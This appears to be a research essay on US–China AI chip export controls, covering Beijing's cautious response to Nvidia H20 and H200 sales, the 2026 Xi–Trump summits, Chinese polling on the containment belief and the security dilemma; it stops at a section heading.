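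In September Xi made his first state visit to Washington in more than a decade, according to *What's next for US-China relations after Xi Jinping’s state visit?* (Hass, Czin and Chan, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two sides would extend their trade truce. Xi's written statement on arrival did not mention a trade deal and said that the two countries "should be partners, not rivals", according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). Ng's list of what the Beijing and Washington meetings produced does not mention chips. The items are the two boards, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

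The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Xinhua's Chinese account does not mention chips or export controls. In it, Xi says the two sides should lengthen their list of areas of cooperation and shorten their list of problems. He says they should constructively manage (建设性管控) differences they cannot settle for now and keep them from escalating. He adds that carrying out the presidents' agreements is the key to keeping relations steady, and that communication between the two governments' teams also has to keep up. This may have been a mild complaint about Trump's officials, whose new rule, according to MOFCOM, departed from the leaders' consensus.

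AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the Chinese account also left out the truce, rare earths and China's promises to buy American farm goods. Beijing kept most of the difficult subjects out of its public summary, so the omission of chips does not mean that it had stopped caring about them.

### Why Beijing welcomed Trump anyway

Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, two days after Washington issued the rule. Xi had not met any other foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012, according to Ng, and he was returning a gesture Trump had made in Washington two months before.

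Part of the explanation is that Beijing seems to blame people in the US government other than Trump for the rule. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that officials in Beijing saw divisions inside the administration as a cause of the latest curbs. That gave them a reason to stay close to the president. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM, made a similar point in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), saying that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

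Trump soon gave Beijing some support for this view. Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, had resigned as head of Nvidia in November over a scandal, and within days of the summit Trump lobbied the company to take him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that the Chinese would take this as proof that Trump believes in technology exports to China, whatever others in Washington want.

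But the rule seems unlikely to be the work of junior officials acting on their own. China Money Network reports that the agencies run by Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, helped draft it. Both men sat beside Trump when he met Xi. If Trump disliked the rule, he could have delayed it until after the summit. Blaming factions also suits Beijing, because it lets Xi be friendly with Trump without appearing to accept the rule.

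Beijing had other reasons to stay calm. Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, so a crisis with Washington would come at a bad time. He and Trump expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, before the truce expired and before a new US Congress, likely to demand stricter controls, took office in January. The rule's effect was also uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, but how much of that China loses depends on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule. Zhou said that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies.

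Beijing gave a warm reception but conceded little of substance. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told AsiaOne that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised.

MOFCOM took the same approach on 24 November, when it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension would have run out three days later, so Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse. But the extension lasts only until 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

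### Pace and aim

Hardliners in China reply that a truce can change the pace of American policy but not its aim. A month before the Busan truce, Li Yan, the researcher at the state security ministry's think tank, called the technology contest long and high-pressure. A new chip rule three days before a friendly summit is consistent with her view. Some less hawkish scholars agree. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who doubts that Washington can keep up its pressure on China, called the Shenzhen meeting the year's "friendliest, most positive". But he told China Money Network that it would not change America's choice to compete, and that China should have no "excessive illusions". The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2026) reviewed Chinese forecasts and found that analysts almost unanimously expect the rivalry to last.

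The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the pace is worth bargaining over. Wu Xinbo thinks it is, because three years of stability would win "time and space for our development". In *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?*, Yu (2026) likewise finds that Beijing's priority is to gain time for technological self-reliance. If China learns to make better chips during a calm period, later American restrictions will hurt it less, even if Washington's aim never changes. This reasoning depends on China using the time better than the United States does. That is doubtful for chips, since Epoch AI's researchers do not expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

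Several of these scholars want to manage the dispute even though they believe the United States is trying to contain China. In one interview, Tu spoke of American attempts to "isolate and contain China" and also recommended more trade with the United States. How much they can hope to gain from bargaining depends on who they think is driving containment. In Jia's account, it comes from departments and Congress when the president does not restrain them, so a good relationship with the president can change policy. If Li is right that Washington as a whole wants to shut China out, bargaining can only delay the next restriction.

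Someone who believes the US is trying to contain China cannot sensibly rely on American promises, but can still make small exchanges and complete each one before starting the next, so that China loses little if Washington breaks off. Shen's step-by-step purchases and MOFCOM's six-week extension both fit this approach, but they would also suit a government that thought the dispute could be settled and wanted to keep some leverage until it was. Beijing's friendliness towards Trump in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Xi has changed his mind about American intentions.

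## Why did Beijing hold back when Washington offered better chips?

Beijing has repeatedly asked Washington to relax the chip controls, yet when Washington did so in 2025, Chinese officials restricted what their own companies could buy. In November 2026, hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. Beijing's decisions look more like an effort to protect Chinese chipmakers while giving AI companies a few foreign chips for training their models than an attempt to avoid a trap, as many Chinese commentators described the American offer.

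### The H20's return

On 9 April 2025, during the tariff war, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, according to Asia Times. In June, American and Chinese negotiators met in London, where Beijing agreed to ease its export controls on some metals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the H20's return on a visit to Beijing in mid-July. In *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls*, Liu and Lu (2025) attributed its return to progress in the June talks.

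Chinese officials did not treat this as a favour. The foreign ministry repeated its usual warning against politicising trade, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, MOFCOM's spokesperson was blunter, urging Washington to abandon "zero-sum thinking" and keep removing restrictions, and saying that "suppression and containment lead nowhere". The spokesperson also complained about Washington's May 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

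Beijing had little reason to be grateful, because lifting the three-month-old ban only let China buy again what it had been able to buy in March. Washington had also given up very little, if the Beijing scholar Zhang Xin was right that the H20 could not threaten America's lead.

### The alleged backdoors

On 31 July, about two weeks after Huang's announcement, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into the device. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that the regulator said it had learned from American AI experts that someone could shut the chip down remotely or use it to track its users' location. Nvidia disputed this. The next day, *People's Daily* ran a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*.

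The fear of a backdoor had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed that spring to make exported AI chips report their location. But the regulator asked for an explanation and did not say it had found a backdoor. Chinese companies had been buying the H20 since 2024, so the timing suggests that the chip's return prompted the summons at least as much as any new discovery did.

Few managers would choose a chip for a bank or a power grid after a regulator had questioned its safety, even without proof. Wang and Delach judge in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the accusation was damaging enough to deter Chinese organisations from using the H20 in critical infrastructure.

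The pressure continued in September, when China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip weakened to comply with American rules. The companies lost little at the time. They were already reluctant to buy the chip because it was expensive for its performance, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026).

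In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Both news reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, Beijing was already closing parts of the market to Nvidia before Washington offered anything better than the H20.

### The offer of December 2025

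On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is a Hopper chip, from an older generation than Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, which Trump excluded. Its processing performance was still nearly ten times the previous American limit for China, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in a Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*.

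Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the offer the next day, said that the ministry had noticed the reports and that China always favoured "mutual benefit through cooperation". Geopolitechs found this notably more positive than MOFCOM's statement on the H20. But the two ministries often differ in tone, and the foreign ministry had also been restrained in July, so the contrast is weak evidence that Beijing had changed its mind.

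Meanwhile, China's planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba and other large companies to ask how many H200s they needed. People familiar with the discussions told the media that Beijing would regard any purchases as a temporary remedy for the shortage of training chips. They expected officials to convey the decision through "window guidance", or unpublished, informal instructions to companies. Beijing could then change its mind without explaining itself to Washington or the Chinese public.

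The conditions Washington published in January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China. They also limited China to half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides*.

### How many H200s arrived

Because Beijing made its decisions privately, most of the evidence comes from leaks. DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* (2026) reported on 14 January that Chinese customs were not letting in Nvidia's H200 chips. Yet that month Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Both reports can be true because customs can block chips that a company has permission to order. American officials caused delays too. Wang and Delach write that by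 early February the State Department was pushing for tighter terms and a security review before customers got their licences.

Nvidia restarted production of the H200 in March after receiving Chinese orders. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at SMU in Singapore, thought trade talks in Paris had probably made this possible. But in late April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China had still not bought any H200s. According to Trivium China, *Global Times* blamed Nvidia for demanding payment in advance with no refunds. On those terms, a Chinese buyer risked losing its money if American policy changed again.

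ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Beijing was approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed for it outside the mainland. Most were to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

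*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) and *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), both Reuters reports carried by AsiaOne, describe the situation in November. The published figures differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 400,000 | H200s that Beijing let three companies order | MERICS |
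| Late April | None | H200s sold to China so far | Trivium China |
| July | Under 200,000 | Total that Beijing might approve, for training only | AsiaOne |
| August | Up to 100,000 per company | H200s licensed by Washington | James |
| 6 November | About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong | AsiaOne |
| 6 November | About 10,000 per company | H200s that several internet companies had received | AsiaOne |
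| 17 November | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | AsiaOne |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. An H200 sells for roughly $30,000 to $40,000, according to the technology writer Su Yang, so $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 80,000. At the same prices, 600,000 would cost at least $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the unnamed people who gave Reuters the 600,000 figure may have been wrong.

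Most likely, by late 2026 tens of thousands of H200s had reached the mainland and Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Small numbers had also arrived through intermediaries. On 12 November, the foreign ministry took a question about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research for the Chinese military, had acquired several H200s. Its spokesperson claimed not to know about the case but accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

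If the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing was forgoing a great deal of computing power. An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimates the chips in storage would have about four-fifths of the computing power of Huawei's production for 2026.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). When asked about the halt the next day, Guo said only that China had explained its position on American chips many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

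### The case for buying

Chinese supporters of H200 imports pointed to the shortage of chips for training. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told *Caixin*, a business magazine, that Chinese chips had only caught up with the H20. According to MERICS, Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said imports could relieve the pressure on AI research. His view carries some weight because he represents the industry that competes with Nvidia.

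Su Yang added that Chinese companies had built their models to run on Hopper chips. They could use H200s immediately, but would have to rewrite much of their software for a new type of chip.

Wu Zihao, a former TSMC engineer, estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million AI chips. Huawei had shipped between 500,000 and a million, mostly to government-backed buyers. Its Chinese rival Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025 and expected to sell about 150,000 in 2026. By Wu's estimate, 400,000 H200s would meet at most a tenth of the demand by number, leaving Chinese chipmakers plenty of customers. Analysts Cao interviewed for *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* also thought the market had room for both Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers.

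But Wu worried that dependence on Nvidia's software might eventually become impossible to reverse. The cloud company's representative disagreed, pointing out that China had once imported all its computers and later learned to make them.

### The case that the offer was a trap

Hu Xijin, the former editor of *Global Times*, called the offer a *yangmou* (阳谋), a strategy carried out in plain sight. He thought Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies using American chips so that China would feel less urgency about making its own. Other commentators called the H200 a "poison pill", according to ThePrint's *China isn’t impressed with Trump H200 chip offer*.

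Such a strategy can work even when everyone sees it, because each company gains by buying the better chip, even if that keeps the country dependent. Only the government can stop this, by limiting all companies' purchases at once.

Lutnick's public remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" supported Hu's claim. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Star that the H200 decision was mainly an attempt to slow China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry, though it might also be a gesture of goodwill.

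These warnings were more persuasive because Washington had cut off the H20 chip without notice in April 2025. A commentary in DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, warned that Washington could withdraw the next permission "with a single tweet". Shen Yi's comparison to a house built on someone else's foundation applies to programs written for Nvidia's tools as well as to the chips.

Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecoms commentator, went further, saying China didn't need the H200 at all. He wrote that there had been no shortage after China stopped buying the H20, and that some data centres even had spare capacity. He thought Nvidia was simply clearing unsold stock.

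Later events weaken this argument. Nvidia restarted production in March 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if it had too many unsold chips. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Demand was so strong that Chinese companies also ordered much weaker chips. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American limits. Kwon puts total Chinese orders above six million, twice what Nvidia can make for the whole world in 2027. The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese companies considered poor value in 2025.

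### Quotas as a compromise

Some officials wanted to let companies buy H200s in proportion to the Chinese chips they bought. At a hypothetical ratio of two Chinese chips for each H200, a company that wanted 50,000 H200s would have to order 100,000 chips from Huawei or its Chinese rivals. Hu wanted something similar, arguing that every purchase of an American chip should speed up China's progress.

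Under a quota like this, the company cannot have all its H200s if Chinese factories cannot deliver the 100,000 chips. A commentary from the Wu Xiaobo Channel, a Chinese business media company, cited reports that only about a fifth of the chips made in SMIC's 7-nanometre process worked, compared with three-fifths at TSMC. Beijing was still considering the idea in early 2026, according to Wang and Delach, and has not announced such a rule.

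By July, officials seem to have preferred to divide the market by use. The technology publication The Information reported that officials would allow limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. This would reserve the larger part of the market for Chinese chipmakers, since the Wu Xiaobo Channel reported that 57.6 percent of AI chips in Chinese data centres were used for inference in 2024 and 33 percent for training.

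### Distrust, protection or bargaining?

Chinese commentators most often attributed Beijing's caution to distrust of American supply. That explains why officials did not want companies to build long-term plans around the H200, but not why they kept so many of the chips out of the mainland. Even if Washington stopped later shipments, it could not easily take back chips already installed in a Chinese data centre. After the ZTE affair, the same distrust led Chinese companies to stockpile.

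If the chips had a backdoor, someone might be able to disable them after delivery. But Beijing allowed ByteDance and Tencent, which serve hundreds of millions of Chinese users, to install H200s, so it apparently considered the risk tolerable for some commercial uses.

Beijing's actions fit better with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. It closed state-funded data centres to foreign chips, tried to reserve inference (running finished models) for Chinese chips, and allowed small exceptions for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. It refused to import H200s more freely for training, even though Chinese chipmakers could not have met that demand. Freer imports could still have hurt them, because H200s bought for training can also be used for inference, and officials would struggle to check how each one was used. Companies with plenty of H200s would also have less reason to do the hard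 work of adapting their training to Huawei's chips.

Beijing may also have been bargaining for something better. Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) called the approval a diplomatic victory for China and part of an exchange of "rare earths for chips". If that exchange had worked, Beijing had reason to hold out for further concessions. MOFCOM had responded to the H20's return by asking the US to lift more restrictions, and Fu thought China hoped to buy Blackwell chips.

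One Chinese chip analyst predicted in December 2025 that Beijing would be more likely to approve the H200 if relations with Washington improved. Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, but the large shipments still did not go through. There is also no public sign that Beijing asked for anything in return for accepting them, although it could have done so privately.

The three motives can operate together, but future decisions could show which matters most. Nvidia plans to start commercial shipments of the RTX Pro 5500 in early 2027, and Chinese companies want it mainly for inference, where Chinese chips are strongest. If Beijing lets them import as many as Nvidia can supply, protecting Chinese chipmakers will look like a weaker explanation, because the cards compete directly with their chips.

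Washington could test whether Beijing held back out of distrust by guaranteeing the supply of chips, as it did for aircraft engines and parts in May 2026. If Beijing then opened its market, it had probably held back mainly because it feared being cut off. Washington could also test whether Beijing was bargaining by offering Blackwell chips. If Beijing accepted large numbers of them after turning away the H200, it had probably been holding out for a better product.

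### Concessions and suspicion

The H200 offer did little to reduce suspicion among the Chinese experts who discussed it publicly. Two of them saw it as part of a strategy they already believed Washington was pursuing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Star that the offer pointed to "a more volatile, transactional model of tech containment". Chen Li of Anbound, a Beijing think tank, expected Washington to keep tightening its controls on the best technology while licensing slightly older products.

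Beijing held back partly because Washington charged for permission to sell the H200, could withdraw that permission, and continued to restrict chipmaking tools. Some theories of rivalry predict that concessions calm the other side, but a concession is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile government would be unlikely to make it. An American government that wanted to keep China dependent on its chips would also have offered the H200.

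Nvidia's withdrawal in November 2026 may deepen the distrust. Kress announced it the day after Washington issued the remote-access rule, so Chinese readers could easily take it as another loss of American supply. But Nvidia may have withdrawn because Beijing, wary of relying on an unreliable supplier, had refused to import the chips.

Permission to buy advanced chipmaking machines would be better evidence of Washington's intentions than permission to buy better chips. The machines would help Chinese companies replace Nvidia's chips, and a US government trying to keep those companies dependent would want to prevent that.

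## How widely and how sincerely is the containment reading held?

Nearly four-fifths of Chinese respondents to a 2025 survey agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). The belief is probably common well beyond the scholars and officials who write about it. But pollsters have asked very little about the chip controls themselves, and people in China have reasons not to answer political questions freely. Xi probably believes the broad charge of containment, since he made a version of it to military officers almost seven years before the controls began.

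### Why public statements are imperfect evidence

Chinese writers run little risk in accusing Washington of containment, but if they blame China for part of the dispute, their work may disappear, as Wu Zihao's 2023 attack on nationalist boasting did. Published writing would therefore contain more accusation than self-criticism even if both were equally common in private. Researchers at state institutes also depend on the government for jobs and access, so agreeing with Xi is the safe choice. They do have some room to differ, and Zhang Xin and Jia Qingguo have given less sinister accounts of American decisions.

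China's leaders also benefit from having an outside enemy to partly blame for a weak economy. This gives them a reason to repeat the accusation, but they may also believe it.

Foreign readers depend on translators, and people who want to warn about China tend to choose alarming passages. In February 2023, a witness showed a US House committee a three-minute film of Xi quotations and called China's leaders "masters at disguising their true intentions". The hawkish Washington think tank FDD published the written testimony, *The Chinese Communist Party's Threat to America* (2023), which says some of the quotations came from once-secret speeches and internal textbooks.

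Readers can misinterpret even a genuine speech. In 2012 Xi gave a speech to China's missile forces, which the *New York Times* used as the main source for an article claiming that Chinese strategists wanted to use nuclear weapons more aggressively. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published a translation of the speech and found no evidence in it that Xi thought about nuclear weapons differently from his predecessors.

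### What the polls asked

Gueorguiev points out in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that government restrictions make it hard for anyone outside the state to survey Chinese citizens. The longest recent series of polls comes from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Da Wei directs. The center ran its first poll a month after the October 2022 chip rules, for *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023), and first reported a figure for containment in the 2024 edition.

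The Carter Center, an American non-profit, has worked on two other polls. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports a telephone survey from 2025. For *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) asked members of a Chinese survey company's panel how Beijing should respond to the chip restrictions.

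| Dates | Respondents | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 2,661, online | Main reason for US–China tension | Nearly 40% blamed the US alone | Center for International Security and Strategy |
| April 2024 | 2,662, online | Which statements about US strategy do you agree with? | 87.6%: the US is trying to contain China's development | Center for International Security and Strategy |
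| April–June 2025 | 1,002, telephone | Is the US a friend to China? | 17% yes, 83% no | Kafura and colleagues |
| July and September 2025 | 2,000, online | Which statements about US strategy do you agree with? | 78.8%: the US is attempting to contain China's development and rise | Center for International Security and Strategy |
| October 2025–January 2026 | 2,506, panel | Preferred response to US chip restrictions | 40% restrict rare earths; 35% invest more in Chinese chips; 21% get round the rules through other countries; 4% negotiate | Zeller and colleagues |

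The two containment figures suggest a nine-point fall, but the wording changed slightly between the surveys. In 2025, the center also had some respondents read a positive, negative or neutral news report before answering questions about the United States, which may have affected the result.

Neither figure shows that people had weighed the containment theory against the American explanation. In 2024 respondents could choose more than one statement about Washington's aims. The options were that it wanted to contain China, promote "peaceful evolution" (the party's term for undermining communist rule without war), avoid war, compete healthily or seek shared prosperity. No option described a country protecting its own security, so someone who was merely suspicious of Washington might have chosen containment as the nearest fit. The English version of the 2024 report also describes this finding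 as a belief that Washington wants to "suppress" China's development, which leaves unclear whether respondents meant containment or the milder charge of suppression.

The 2024 sample was also far better educated than the Chinese population. About 85 percent of respondents had a college education.

The evidence on chips is thin. Zeller and colleagues asked what China should do, not why Washington had imposed the restrictions. Respondents showed little enthusiasm for negotiating over chips, although 57 percent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement. More chose restricting rare earths than investing in Chinese chipmaking, which Zeller and colleagues attribute partly to frustration with American economic policy. But restricting rare earths had worked for Beijing in 2025, and respondents may simply have chosen it for that reason.

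Technology does not seem to dominate how ordinary Chinese people see relations with the United States. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, 44 percent rated a technological blockade of China as a high or fairly high threat, but only 8 percent named technological competition as the most important influence on relations, compared with 52 percent for economic and trade interests. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports a late 2025 survey in which 73 percent called the United States a threat to China's security, yet 68 percent thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation.

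Opinions also change with events. The two governments announced a tariff truce on 12 May 2025, while Kafura and colleagues' survey was under way. The proportion calling the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the announcement to 20 percent afterwards. People may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their answers after noticing that official media had become friendlier. When the survey asked what had contributed most to China's economic outlook, only 21 percent chose US economic restrictions and 19 percent chose youth unemployment, according to NORC, the American research organisation that ran the poll. Respondents were evidently willing to name domestic problems to a telephone interviewer.

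### Can respondents answer freely?

China Leadership Monitor points out that a person who receives a survey link on their phone never learns who the researchers are or whether the government can see the answers. The telephone survey produced at least one suspicious result. Respondents named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends, which the survey's co-author Yawei Liu said "counters common sense in China". The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that the researchers suspected self-censorship and fear of monitoring.

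Researchers can estimate self-censorship with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, so they can agree with it without having to admit it. If the average is 1.4 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

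*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* found that support for the Communist Party exceeded 90 percent when researchers asked directly but was between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found a gap of 16 to 22 percentage points across four measures of support for the government. The gap was widest among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and online surveys often overrepresent young city-dwellers.

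If self-censorship inflated the 2025 containment figure by the same amount, the true share would be between 57 and 63 percent, still a majority. This estimate is rough, because criticising the party is riskier than doubting its account of American policy.

### Does foreign pressure make people more hostile?

Experiments partly avoid this problem. Researchers remind a randomly chosen group of some American action and compare its answers with the rest. Both groups should be equally cautious, so caution distorts the difference between their answers less than the answers themselves. But a reminder can also prompt people to give the answer they consider patriotic.

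Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, studied how Chinese internet users responded to American pressure over China's currency. They tested whether threats changed people's interests, stirred their national identity or gave them new information about who would gain from a change of policy. The results favoured the last explanation, in which threats could reduce support for the change because people revised their views of who would gain and lose from it. Similarly, someone who learns that Washington is withholding a chip may decide that China needs its own without becoming more nationalistic.

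For *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three online experiments between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 people. In the first, a reminder that the United States had raised trade barriers doubled the share who wanted China to raise its own, from 13 to 26 percent. In the other two, on technology, people reminded of American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour technological cooperation with foreign companies.

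In the trade experiments, a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the effect, and most of the effect came from lower support for open trade with all countries. American pressure may therefore increase support for self-reliance more than it increases hostility to Americans. The samples were younger and better educated than the population, but the effects were broadly similar across age, income and education.

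Reminders of AI rivalry or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies also made internet users more willing to share personal data with private companies. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) attribute this mainly to nationalism, because the effect was strongest among men and college graduates. They conclude that such reminders can make people more willing to share data with the government too. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people rally to the state. But the reminders also strengthened the belief that Chinese companies need data to compete in AI, so people may have been responding to new information, as in the currency study.

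The 2018 tariffs provide some non-experimental evidence. Sha (2023), in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, found that trust in Americans fell further, and nationalism rose more, in parts of China that traded heavily with the United States. The effect on trust was small. The effect on nationalism was larger but less certain, because Sha had only one earlier survey to check whether nationalism in the regions was already diverging.

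The tone of the news also affects how people rate the United States. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, people who read a negative report gave the country 35 points out of 100, while those who read a neutral one gave it 50. Four-fifths of the respondents relied on news media to understand other countries. A government that controls most of those media can therefore make the public more or less hostile, so public anger at a policy is weak evidence that the policy itself caused it.

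### Do China's leaders mean it?

The containment charge is plainly more than a slogan for domestic use, because Chinese leaders now also make it to foreigners. On a state visit to the United States in 2015, Xi spoke hopefully of peaceful coexistence between equals, but at home he warned the armed forces that growing rivalry was all but unavoidable, according to The Japan Times (2023). The difference between the two messages has since narrowed. McGregor, in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, dates the change to a meeting in Alaska in March 2021, when China's top diplomat, Yang Jiechi, openly criticised American claims to speak for the world. Xi accused Biden of containment in person in 2023 and 2024, although official English translations still soften some of the wording.

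A second check is to compare public remarks with private ones. In November 2015 Xi told military leaders that parts of the West would never welcome a powerful China run by the Communist Party, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *New York Times*. If the accusation were only for show, Xi would have had less reason to make it out of public hearing. But a commander who wants his officers to prepare for war also has reason to stress the threat, so the speech may not reveal what Xi privately believed.

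Chinese leaders since Deng Xiaoping have voiced fears of American-led containment in public or in internal speeches, according to China Leadership Monitor. The chip controls therefore seem to have confirmed an old suspicion, which may be why relaxing them has done so little to remove it.

The evidence is weaker on the last check, whether Beijing makes sacrifices it would make only if it believed the containment reading. China has spent heavily on its own chips and gone without many of Nvidia's, but a government that merely considered American supply unreliable, or wanted to protect Huawei, might have done the same. Giving up on economic agreements with Washington altogether would be a clearer sign, because it would make little sense unless Beijing thought American policy could not change. Beijing instead kept to the trade truce even after the remote-access rule, though a government convinced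 of American hostility might also do that to buy time.

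## Have the controls set off a spiral of hostility?

Beijing kept the trade truce after the remote-access rule of November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a spiral of hostility. In such a spiral, each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds in kind, so fear and conflict keep growing. China's replies to American export controls became faster and much heavier between October 2022 and October 2025, but the largest exchange ended in a bargain at Busan, and nothing as large has followed. The controls, along with tariffs and older quarrels, seem to have raised hostility without causing it to keep growing.

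### The security dilemma

Even states that only want to be left alone can frighten one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors, but governments have few precautions that are so harmless.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a strong fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but that fleet could also stop German trade and cut off German colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but he overlooked the trade and the colonies, which German leaders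 knew Britain could seize in any quarrel.

Chip controls could work in the same way, even if neither government wants to harm the other. An American official who fears Chinese AI weapons restricts the chips that could train them. The restriction also affects Chinese companies with no military business, and it reminds Beijing that Washington can cut off something China needs. Beijing then imposes export controls on minerals that American factories need, and Washington has a new danger to worry about.

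But if one side wants to dominate the other, the conflict is real and better understanding will not remove it. It is hard to tell which is the case, even in hindsight. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis admits that he has given different answers over the years about whether the Cold War arose from each side's search for safety.

### When firmness provokes and when it restrains

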